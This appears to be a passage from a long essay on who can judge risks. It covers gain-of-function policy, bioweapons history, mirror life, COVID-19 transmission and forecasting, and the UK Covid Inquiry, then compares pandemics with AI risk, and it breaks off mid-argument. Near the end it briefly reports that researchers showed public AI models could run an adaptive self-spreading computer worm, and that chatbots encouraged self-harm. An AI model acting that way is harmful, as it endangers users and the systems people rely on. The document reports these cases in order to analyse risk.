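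The policy (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research that could significantly harm society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, including making an agent more transmissible, helping it evade immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. Earlier rules mostly required closer review of such work, often for a fixed list of pathogens.

Under the new rules, the lead scientist first decides whether the proposed work meets the definition, and must state the decision in writing. If the work might meet it, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to weigh risks against benefits. The committee needs at least five members who know enough life science to do this and have no stake in the project. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents. A single independent federal body then reviews the proposal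 and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

This sequence partly addresses a 2012 complaint by Paul Keim, then the NSABB's acting chair, that the rules did not require review by disinterested parties. But the scientist who wants to do the experiment still makes the first decision, which requires predicting misuse as well as biology. Esvelt doubts that most scientists would notice if their own work happened to supply what a mass murderer needed. Funding agencies and audits can catch what a scientist misses if their reviewers know more about misuse than the applicants do.

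Specialists on both sides of the 2014 dispute dislike the result. *科技导报* quotes Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter oversight for more than a decade, as saying the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears for the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they have published it and the review system is in place.

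The policy does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves certain foreign countries or institutions. An interagency group will instead monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

All of these rules are based on the assumption that information about pathogens is dangerous because someone could follow it. Social scientists who study weapons programmes have questioned how far that is true. They point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and that written instructions do not fully convey.

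Kathleen Vogel, who trained as a chemist before turning to the social study of science, investigated one of the experiments that had alarmed security officials. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and commentators took this as proof that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel interviewed the researchers and found that, although the paper didn't show it, the work depended on craft skills that members of the laboratory had learned from one another over years, and that even experienced members could not always get a familiar step to work.

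Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation, reached a similar conclusion about whole programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In the 1980s, Soviet officials moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received full written procedures and experienced staff from older sites, but still took about five years to start producing the weapon. Bad management and secrecy, which kept scientists from sharing what they knew, made matters worse in several countries. A review on Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises the book as showing that the world is not simply living on borrowed time, because the obstacles of expertise and organisation are real.

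Biologists who read the same scientific literature often end up more worried. Esvelt estimates that at least 30,000 people have the skills to assemble an influenza virus, and infers that publishing the details of a pandemic-capable one would give all of them a weapon. Published papers encourage this view because they rarely describe the months of failed attempts that preceded a success. Interviews and archives correct for that, but they are also a skewed sample because they mostly concern secretive state programmes from decades ago.

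Both camps cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 after failing to kill anyone with biological agents. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation treats that failure as evidence that biological weapons are hard to make and spread. Esvelt points to cult member Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training who wanted to obtain Ebola, and thinks someone with Endo's education could do far more today.

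Historians and Esvelt are partly answering different questions. The older weapons programmes worked mainly on agents such as anthrax, which does not pass from person to person, so their staff had to produce and disperse large quantities. Much of the difficulty that historians describe came from this work. A contagious virus would reproduce itself, and Esvelt thinks nobody has attempted a pandemic because nobody has yet known of a suitable virus. The historical evidence is therefore strong on attacks by untrained people using the older agents, but weaker on what a skilled virologist could do with a contagious virus. It also cannot show how much practical skill commercial services and AI models will replace.

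Neither laboratory experience nor the history of state programmes is much help in judging who would want to cause a pandemic. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticises policymakers for assuming, with little analysis of adversaries or their skills and resources, that terrorists seek mass casualties. Terrorism analysts are the natural people to ask, but the 2026 US policy does not require an institution's review committee to include one.

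### What surveys of specialists have found

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and two colleagues (2015) tried to measure what people in this divided field believed. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and may then revise their own. The 59 participants included current and former officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs. The main question was how likely it was that a biological weapons attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years.

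According to Climateer Invest's *Risk* (2015), which reprints an account from the news site Ars Technica, the answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. The range was this wide even after participants had read one another's reasons, so the average does not describe a shared view. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the others. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Bioterror Threat Perceived as Real but Low, Says Survey of Scientists* (2015) similarly reports that most life scientists surveyed for the National Research Council doubted that research with both good and harmful uses would help anyone carry out an attack in the following five years. Biologists may be less worried because they know how often experiments fail, or because few of them deal with people who mean harm.

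The ten years ended in 2025 without any publicly known attack of that size. One outcome cannot show who was right, but a forecaster who gave the average answer, 57.5%, would have a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The threshold was also far below a catastrophe. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. Someone certain that a similar attack would happen could have answered 100% without thinking civilisation was at risk.

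Estimates of damage vary as much as estimates of likelihood. A writer in MIT Technology Review compared seven published projections of deaths from an anthrax attack, found that they differed enormously, and concluded that the data were too limited for accurate projections.

In August 2026 a post on a forum for effective altruists, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, reviewed the evidence on what specialists think about the larger danger. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and one of its main funders has given over $290 million for biosecurity. The post's author found three relevant studies and trusted only one.

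The first was a 2023 forecasting project with 80 specialists in existential risk, 42% of whom had attended an effective altruism meeting. Only 12 had a background in synthetic biology, and they were graduate students. By the end, these students put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100 at 0.8% and the chance of extinction from one at 1%. Extinction would also be a catastrophe, so the second figure should not exceed the first unless different students answered the two questions. The second study was a 2025 survey about AI and biological risk. Its organisers approached 1,500 specialists and got complete answers from 46, or 3%. They had warned that the survey would take 5 to 15 hours, so it probably appealed most to people who already cared about the subject.

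The post's author preferred the third study, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 of 25 invited specialists took part. They expressed considerable concern about engineered pathogens, but slightly more about natural ones. The author's preference for this study is hard to share because of how the panel was chosen. Sabra and colleagues recruited in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, partly by asking participants to suggest others, which tends to produce panels of people who know and agree with each other. They also deliberately left out specialists in the new technologies under discussion. The post's author missed the survey by Boddie and colleagues, but that survey asked about attacks in general and would not have filled the gap.

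The complaint that nobody has good data still seems right. The author proposes a large survey of virologists and biosecurity specialists, chosen without regard to how concerned they are. One commenter suggested asking them about particular steps, such as whether a beginner could carry out a certain technique, instead of how afraid they are of a pandemic. Such questions would better match what each specialist knows, because a virologist's overall fear includes guesses about terrorists and health ministries.

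### Mirror life

Specialists from several of the relevant fields worked out a joint position on one biological danger, mirror life, before anyone could build it. Many molecules in living cells could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form of each main type. Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms made from the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some synthetic biologists hoped eventually to make a whole mirror cell.

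In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria and published a technical report of about 300 pages with their reasons. Several were among the few people who might have built one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. She and other would-be builders could judge how far off a mirror bacterium was, and the group thought it would take at least a decade, but the builders could not have predicted its effects from their own work. Immunologists explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond to reversed ones. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists considered whether the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could attack a mirror bacterium, and specialists in plant disease considered whether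 crops could resist it. Together they concluded that a mirror bacterium might cause lethal infections in many species and spread with little to stop it, and that nobody should make one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

The warning deserves more weight than a petition with as many signatures, because different people tested different steps of the argument. Those who gave up a line of research also went against their own professional interest. But no one has a mirror bacterium to examine, so the argument rests on experiments with single molecules and on general theory. The authors were also not a random sample of their disciplines. Scientists who found the danger unconvincing had no reason to sign, and those who did sign included Esvelt, Relman and Inglesby, who had been warning about engineered pathogens for years.

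Supporters of the warning met other researchers at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss where to set the limits. The clearest official response so far is a footnote in the US policy of July 2026 that lists creating mirror organisms among the kinds of research the government will not fund. According to *科技导报*, no government has yet passed a law against such work, and scientists disagree about the ban. A limit on federal money does not bind private companies or other countries. It also leaves open which work on mirror molecules would count as a step towards a mirror organism. The chemists who make the molecules can judge that best, but they would also lose funding if the limit were set at too early a step.

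## Which disciplines were right about COVID-19

COVID-19 allows a better test of specialists' judgement than the warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody can check yet. From early 2020, virologists, epidemiologists, engineers, economists and many people with no relevant training made public claims about the disease, and researchers have since compared some of those claims with what happened. Who was right depends on the question. Physicists and engineers did well on how the virus moves through a room, but that didn't make them especially good at predicting how many people would die.

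### How the virus travels

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. According to the WHO, the virus spread on contaminated surfaces and in large droplets, which fall to the ground near the person who coughs them out, so people should wash their hands and keep their distance. But if the virus also spread in aerosols, particles small enough to float and be breathed in, people in a stuffy room also needed open windows and well-fitting masks, even if they sat far apart.

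The WHO relied on specialists in infection prevention and control, who work mainly on stopping infections in hospitals. Scientists who study airborne particles objected. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, backed by 239 scientists, for health authorities to take airborne spread seriously.

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, set out the case against the WHO's position. Several of them had taken part in the dispute, so their account of their opponents' motives needs more caution than their physics. WHO guidance said that particles larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) fall to the ground within a metre or two. Jimenez and his colleagues put the true boundary at 60 to 100 microns. In still air, a small particle falls at a steady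 speed that depends on the square of its diameter:

falling speed = (particle density × gravity × diameter²) ÷ (18 × viscosity of air)

By this formula, a 5-micron drop of water takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, a 30-micron drop about a minute, and a 100-micron drop about five seconds. A 100-micron drop has 8,000 times the mass of a 5-micron one, so the WHO had misclassified a wide range of particles. The engineer William Wells had published roughly the right boundary in 1934. The error seems to date from the 1960s, when tuberculosis was the only major disease that doctors accepted as airborne. Tuberculosis has to reach the deepest part of the lung, and only particles smaller than about 5 microns can get there. Later writers apparently confused that size with the size of particles that stay in the air.

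The infection-control specialists' main evidence was that people mostly caught COVID-19 from others nearby. This didn't favor droplets over aerosols, because aerosols would also mostly infect people nearby. They are most concentrated near the mouth and thin out as they mix with the air in the room. Some specialists also expected an airborne disease to be more contagious, as measles is, but tuberculosis of the lungs spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. A review commissioned by the WHO, written by a team with no aerosol scientists, considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. Nobody had managed that for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox either.

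The aerosol scientists relied on cases that droplets could not easily explain. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people who attended fell ill. In quarantine hotels, guests infected people they had never met. Hospital staff caught the virus despite surgical masks and eye protection, and in experiments animals caught it through shared air.

These cases prove that the virus can travel through the air, but they do not show what share of infections happen that way. Physicists can calculate how long a particle floats, but virologists have to find out how much virus it carries, and epidemiologists have to trace who infected whom. Jimenez and his colleagues concluded that most spread was probably airborne, but some specialists still disagreed years later. While the UK Covid-19 Inquiry was examining healthcare, its chair noted in a ruling that experts and witnesses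 were not unanimous about how the virus spreads, and agreed even less about when health workers need tight-fitting respirators.

The dispute also did not divide neatly by discipline. Jimenez is a chemist and Linsey Marr is an engineer, but their co-authors include physicians and a hospital microbiologist.

### Why the older view lasted

For most of history, doctors blamed bad air for diseases it did not cause, including cholera and malaria. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, wanted people to avoid contact with the sick, and he complained in a 1910 book that he could not teach them to do this while they believed infection came mainly through the air. He found little evidence of airborne spread and concluded that health officials could discard the idea. Jimenez and his colleagues point out that he treated a lack of evidence as evidence that airborne spread did not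 happen.

Chapin became president of the American Public Health Association, and his view influenced how later researchers interpreted their experiments. Alexander Langmuir, who went on to lead epidemiology at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), worked on a study that reduced crowding in military barracks. Illness fell, and the researchers took this as support for droplet transmission, because they assumed that distance would make no difference to an airborne disease. But moving beds apart also reduces exposure to aerosols.

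Researchers had to meet a much higher standard to show that a disease was airborne than to show that it spread through large droplets. For two years, Wells and two colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. No animals were infected in a second group, whose air had passed under germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. The experiment persuaded doctors in 1962 that tuberculosis was airborne, but measles and chickenpox were not widely accepted as airborne until the 1980s. A 2020 literature review found no direct evidence that large droplets were the main route for any disease.

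The droplet theory also survived because the advice based on it partly worked. Keeping a distance reduces infection by either route, so the advice's success did not reveal the mistake. Many infection-control specialists worked in modern hospitals with good ventilation, where aerosols do less harm than in a classroom, so their experience came from unusually safe buildings. Kahneman and Klein described this problem, in which experts do not get the feedback that would correct them.

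Jimenez and his colleagues also suspect that health authorities wanted to avoid the cost of respirators and better ventilation, and the embarrassment of changing their position. They quote an unnamed government adviser who wanted a way to "save face". Those motives are plausible, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence for them.

The WHO changed its position in stages. In July 2020 it accepted that airborne spread was possible but thought it unlikely outside certain medical procedures. It began promoting ventilation that November, and in April 2021 it said that aerosols were important. In December 2021, 21 months after its tweet, a page on its website clearly described the virus as airborne. In April 2024 it published new terms for all diseases that spread through the air, replacing the division between droplets and aerosols with "infectious respiratory particles" of any size.

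Barry Jones, who chaired an alliance that campaigned for better protection of health workers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of environmental modellers had warned of aerosol spread on 14 April 2020. The modellers were advising the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice in the pandemic. Jones said that the separate body responsible for hospital guidance ignored the warning.

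The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, largely accepted this criticism of the guidance. Its expert evidence on the physics came from a bioengineer, Clive Beggs, who wrote *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission* (2024). In March 2026 the Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) reported that the initial guidance was flawed because it failed to consider how much aerosols spread the virus. Hallett (2026) recommended that the body writing such guidance include experts in viral transmission as well as clinicians, and that it guard against every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule one out. Chapin had instead discounted airborne spread before there was enough evidence to do so.

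### Forecasts of cases and deaths

Forecasting the size of the pandemic required different knowledge. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 specialists and 2,086 laypeople in the UK for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* (2021). Participants gave a best guess for each of four numbers, and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the correct answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the correct answer about three times out of four.

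| Question | Outcome | Specialists' median guess | Laypeople's median guess | Specialists whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
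| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The specialists did better on every question, even when Recchia and his colleagues compared them only with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. But they were far too confident. On average, the outcome fell within 1.8 of a specialist's four ranges, compared with 0.7 for the numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople.

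The gap between specialists and laypeople was smallest on total deaths, partly because the laypeople's other errors tended to offset each other. They thought the virus was much deadlier than it was and would infect far fewer people than it did. Specialists may have done well on fatality rates only because they had read the early estimates. Predicting total deaths also meant predicting what governments and the public would do, which is not part of a statistician's or a doctor's training.

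The study does not allow a ranking of the disciplines because the researchers did not report separate results for each field. They recruited the specialists through social media. The group included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, but only one virologist, and some people belonged to more than one field. The outcomes for infections and fatality rates were themselves estimates that relied on work by one team at Imperial College London.

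In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed a narrower group, 41 researchers who model infectious diseases. They sent out 13 surveys between February and May 2020, and about 19 modellers answered each one. The combined forecast was the average of the modellers' probabilities, so if three of them gave a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of more than 100,000 deaths, it would be 50%.

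In the first four surveys, the modellers' combined forecast of the number of cases by the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the first five, the typical modeller did worse than an imaginary forecaster with no skill who treated every number between the panel's lowest and highest answers as equally likely. From the fifth survey on, the combined forecast was off by only 2.5% on average, though some errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The modellers had begun to receive weekly feedback on 9 March, but testing was also improving, so the feedback may not be the only reason the forecasts got better.

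The modellers' long-range forecasts were more useful. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the modellers gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. Their central estimates, between 150,000 and just over 250,000, were below the 336,802 deaths that one tracking project counted. However, their 90% ranges always included that number. Averaging the forecasts also helped, as the combined forecast was in the more accurate half of the panel on 36 of 44 questions, although it was rarely the most accurate.

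A well-known computer model did much worse. In late March 2020 Christopher Murray, a physician and health economist, and his team at the University of Washington predicted about 81,000 American deaths and an outbreak that would be over by August. The country passed 81,000 deaths in May, and the federal government had been using the team's forecasts. The model fitted a bell-shaped curve to death counts instead of simulating how people infect one another. It relied heavily on data from Wuhan, where a strict lockdown had made deaths fall quickly, so it assumed that American deaths would fall about as fast as they had risen. Murray had excellent credentials in measuring disease, but the forecast was wrong because it assumed the United States would follow Wuhan's path.

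People with forecasting experience but no training in disease sometimes beat the specialists, though the evidence is mixed. Recchia and his colleagues mention a group on the forecasting website Metaculus that outperformed disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But in early May 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected 197,000 American deaths by the end of the year. The modellers came closer with 256,000, and the CDC eventually counted 379,705. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK, in which human forecasters tended to do better than computer models on cases but worse on deaths.

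### What the UK Inquiry found about advisers

Those studies reveal little about the scientists who advised governments, because such people are hard to recruit for surveys. The UK Inquiry could examine them directly. Its first report, published in July 2024, covered the years before the pandemic. According to The Independent, it found that ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion and that advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissent. Civil Service World (2024) reported that the Inquiry called groupthink a "systemic flaw".

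Scientists disagreed about that verdict. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the microbiologist Simon Clarke thought it showed a wider problem in British science. Another scientist replied that researchers constantly challenge each other through peer review, but agreed that government planning needed something similar. Britain had planned mainly for influenza. Peer reviewers check whether a paper supports its conclusions, and would not necessarily have warned officials that they were preparing for the wrong disease.

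The second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), examined SAGE. More than 350 scientists contributed, and it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Its leaders first brought in experts in medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, and later set up groups on subjects such as the environment and social care. Hallett concluded that SAGE had worked well and needed no fundamental change. But its leaders had no systematic way to make sure it covered enough fields. They recruited through existing networks and relied on people who could take time away from their usual jobs, according to the Inquiry's summary (reproduced in East Devon Watch, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

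Even when SAGE had the right experts, they did not always work together. Graham Medley, who helped lead the disease modellers, told the Inquiry that links with the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". This mattered because epidemic models rely on assumptions about how people will behave. Experts still worked in separate groups during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

The idea of "behavioural fatigue" shows the harm that can result when a government makes too little use of the experts available to it, as also happened with aerosols. In March 2020 the government defended its delay in imposing restrictions partly on the grounds that people would tire of them. Pietrini, Lavazza and Farina (2021), in *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts*, report that most behavioural scientists immediately rejected this claim as unfounded. SAGE had a group of behavioural scientists, but Hallett found that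 the government underused it and also took advice from separate teams in Downing Street and the Cabinet Office.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of the government's pandemic policies, complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that the Inquiry never explored why scientific advisers had accepted assumptions that proved wrong. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the Inquiry did find that scientists, including the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, were wrong to advise against an early lockdown.

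SAGE advised only on scientific matters and left the economic costs of restrictions to others. The Institute for Government reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the Treasury to be more open to different modelling. A critic in UnHerd (2025) argued that the Inquiry itself had ignored economists whose studies found that lockdowns did far more harm than good. Economists disagreed with each other, so adding them would not have settled the question. In March 2020, Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam at the University of Chicago estimated that moderate social distancing would be worth about $8 trillion to the United States. Such estimates depend on the monetary value assigned to each life saved, which is partly a moral choice.

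The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a register of experts willing to advise in a range of emergencies, so that governments would not rely on personal contacts again. It also wanted governments to promptly publish the scientific, economic and social advice they receive, so that scientists outside the advisory groups could find mistakes. The register would help only if the officials who compile it think of the right fields in advance.

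### Outsiders who were right and outsiders who were wrong

Some people outside both public health and aerosol science were also right early. On 10 March 2020 Tomas Pueyo, an engineer by training who worked for an online education company, published an essay explaining that official counts missed most infections and that delay would be deadly. Tens of millions of people read it. A week later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who later wrote the history of airborne transmission with Jimenez, argued in the *New York Times* that officials were wrong to tell the public that masks would not help them. The CDC began recommending face coverings on 3 April.

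Other outsiders were badly wrong. On 16 March the law professor Richard Epstein suggested that about 500 Americans would die, then raised the figure to 5,000. American deaths passed 5,000 in early April. On 19 March Elon Musk predicted close to zero new American cases by the end of April. At the end of April the country was reporting more than 20,000 a day.

Michael Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was right about China but wrong about Israel and the United States. In February 2020 he predicted that China would have about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths, and the official counts in mid-March were almost exactly that. He had noticed that the number of deaths was growing by a smaller percentage each day, and extended the trend. In March he said he would be surprised if more than ten people died in Israel, but more than 3,000 had died there by the end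 of the year. On 25 July he wrote that the American epidemic would be over within four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 deaths. The count passed that figure in August and had more than doubled it by the end of the year.

Levitt's method failed for much the same reason as Murray's. In China, growth slowed because the government confined people to their homes. In the United States, most people could still catch the virus, so infections could rise again whenever people mixed more, as they did that winter. A curve fitted to past deaths doesn't show how many people remain vulnerable or how they will behave. An epidemiologist could have told Levitt this, but a reader who knew only about his Nobel Prize and his success with China had good reason to trust him.

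People who remember only the successful outsiders will overestimate how often outsiders are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 outsiders contradict the specialists and 50 turn out to be right. Journalists later write about 40 of those 50, because a lone dissenter who was right makes a good story, but about only 19 of the 950 who were wrong. The public then remembers 59 outsiders, 68% of whom were right, although the true rate was 5%. Jimenez and his colleagues compare the resistance they met with the treatment of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues in Vienna rejected his evidence that handwashing saved mothers' lives. The comparison may be fair, but there is no list of the nineteenth-century doctors whose ideas were rejected for good reason.

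The aerosol scientists were outsiders in a different sense from Epstein or Levitt. They did not belong to the profession that advised the WHO, but they were specialists on the question of how particles move through air, which they had studied throughout their careers. Levitt was an expert on the structure of molecules who made forecasts about how populations would behave. Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing fits the infection-control specialists better than the aerosol scientists, because the infection-control specialists were making claims about physics.

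### Why one pandemic cannot rank the disciplines

During COVID-19, aerosol scientists knew better than infection-control specialists how long exhaled particles stay in the air. People with relevant training predicted the size of the pandemic better than the public did, but the ranges they gave were much too narrow. These findings concern particular questions and don't show that physicists are generally better judges than doctors, or that epidemiologists always underestimate epidemics.

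The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa is a reason to doubt that last idea. Only 37% of the published forecasts that Recchia and his colleagues cite came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven forecasts that included a best case overestimated deaths even in that case. Someone who had learned from Ebola to discount epidemiologists' warnings would have been badly prepared for COVID-19.

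Britain also had only one SAGE and one pandemic, so nobody can measure how many lives an aerosol scientist on the body that wrote hospital guidance, or economists at SAGE's meetings, would have saved in 2020.

The next pandemic may also require different knowledge. In 2020 the specialists wrongly denied that COVID-19 spread through the air, but during London's cholera epidemic of 1854 the medical establishment made the opposite mistake and blamed foul air. John Snow, a doctor who worked on anaesthetics and was an outsider to public health, knew how gases behave and saw that the pattern of cases did not fit a gas. He traced the disease to a water pump, but the Board of Health rejected his explanation.

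## What the comparison with pandemics shows about AI

John Snow worked out how cholera reached people, although he never learned exactly what caused it and could not have made the bacterium. People who argue about AI use cases like his, and pandemics in general, to support three conclusions, each of which can be accepted without the others. The first is that people who cannot build AI can still judge its risks. The second is that AI companies, like laboratories that hold dangerous viruses, should not be the only judges of their own safety. The third is that governments need biosecurity specialists to assess AI, because it could help someone start a pandemic.

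### Judging an epidemic without engineering a virus

The argument against the builder requirement runs:

1. People can judge the risk of a pandemic without being able to engineer a virus.
2. AI is like a pandemic in the ways that affect who can judge its risks.
3. Therefore people can judge the risk of AI without being able to build it.

Epidemiologists can certainly judge how a disease will spread without being able to make it. They begin with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model it is a product of three quantities:

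R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

With 10 contacts a day, a 5% chance of infection per contact and 5 infectious days, R is 2.5. If people mix at random and never change their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For an R of 2.5, z is about 0.89, so about 89% of people catch the virus. Neither equation depends on whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Real societies are more complicated than these equations assume, and during COVID-19 even specialists with much better models were sometimes too sure of their forecasts. But knowing how to engineer a coronavirus would not have helped them predict how many people would stay at home.

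Biologists agree less about whether outsiders can judge which experiments are dangerous. In an interview about gain-of-function research, Lipsitch told the political scientist Mounk that the controversy concerns a small category of such work, the enhancement of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Identifying that category requires a good knowledge of virology, but not the ability to do the experiments. Other specialists are less willing to accept outsiders' judgment. In *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise*, Mauroni (2026) denied that Asha George should count as an authority on biological weapons. George has a doctorate in public health and used to run the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Mauroni writes about weapons policy and has no advanced degree in public health, so each could accuse the other of working outside their field.

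Epidemiologists also have little data on biological attacks, even less than on laboratory accidents, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Experts can also disagree about what caused a past pandemic. In a 2024 study that the chapter cites, most experts thought COVID-19 probably had a natural origin, but roughly 20% thought some other origin more likely than not. The claim that people can judge pandemic risk without being able to engineer a virus is therefore well supported for how a disease spreads, but much less so for how likely someone is to start an outbreak.

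### Whether AI has a counterpart to epidemiology

To judge AI as epidemiologists judge influenza, people would need good records of the harm it does and models that they had tested against those records. Several groups have started to build both. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, began with databases that collect news reports of AI failures. The number of reports depends on three things:

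reported incidents = uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports rise from 100 to 400 in a year. The count alone cannot show why.

| What changed | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Wider use | 40 million | 100 | 10% | 400 |
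| A more dangerous system | 10 million | 400 | 10% | 400 |
| More press coverage | 10 million | 100 | 40% | 400 |

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which outsiders can tell these explanations apart. California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report collisions, and it records how many miles the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 incidents from a news-based database and found the news a poor substitute. The database contained no incidents in 57% of months, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the events. They concluded that statistical models could not determine how serious a problem was, and that a panel of people who knew the subject had to interpret the results. A panel member would need to understand self-driving cars and accident statistics, but would not need to be able to build a car.

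Nobody records how often people use software to make deepfakes, which are faked video or audio of real people. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate this from how many programmers had bookmarked eight popular tools on a code-sharing website, a far weaker measure than miles driven. They also describe what happens when the public wants an authority and has none. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote on its blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

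Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried similar methods on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. One database listed 2 such harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Epidemiologists would not trust a count of measles cases that could jump this much when a company published a statement. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes using patterns across many outputs of a deployed model to judge a single output, much as doctors use studies of large groups to treat one patient. This approach also requires many examples of failures.

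A counterpart to epidemiology is beginning to exist for AI's common harms, but not for catastrophes. Under Mengesha and colleagues' rule for cases with too little evidence, an analyst should decline to estimate a quantity if the experts' plausible range for it spans more than a factor of 100. Huang's 0% and Hinton's 10–20% are further apart than that, so an analyst applying this rule to AI catastrophe would give no number.

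Epidemiological models may fit computer worms run by AI more closely than they fit other AI dangers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one device to the next. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models could run one. Each infected machine infects others, so a worm has a reproduction number. But this worm changes its strategy as it spreads, so a single measurement of the chance of infection per contact would not stay reliable. Epidemiologists would also have to learn from computer security experts how vulnerable the machines are.

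People can competently judge the risk of a pandemic without being able to create one, so the ability to build a dangerous technology can't be a universal requirement for judging its risks. Applying the requirement to AI alone, on the grounds that outsiders have no tested models of AI catastrophe, would also disqualify the people who build AI, because they have no such models either.

The comparison does not show that any particular person who cannot build AI is competent to judge its risks. Epidemiologists earned their credibility on the spread of disease by collecting data and testing their models, and that credibility does not extend to a philosopher, an economist or a virologist who warns about AI. Anyone who claims a similar role has to show what evidence they have in place of outbreak data.

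### AI companies as leaking laboratories

The comparison between AI companies and virus laboratories concerns trust more than knowledge:

1. A laboratory that holds dangerous viruses should not be the only judge of its own safety, because an accident could hurt outsiders and the laboratory has an interest in carrying on.
2. AI companies are like such laboratories.
3. Therefore AI companies should not be the only judges of their own safety.

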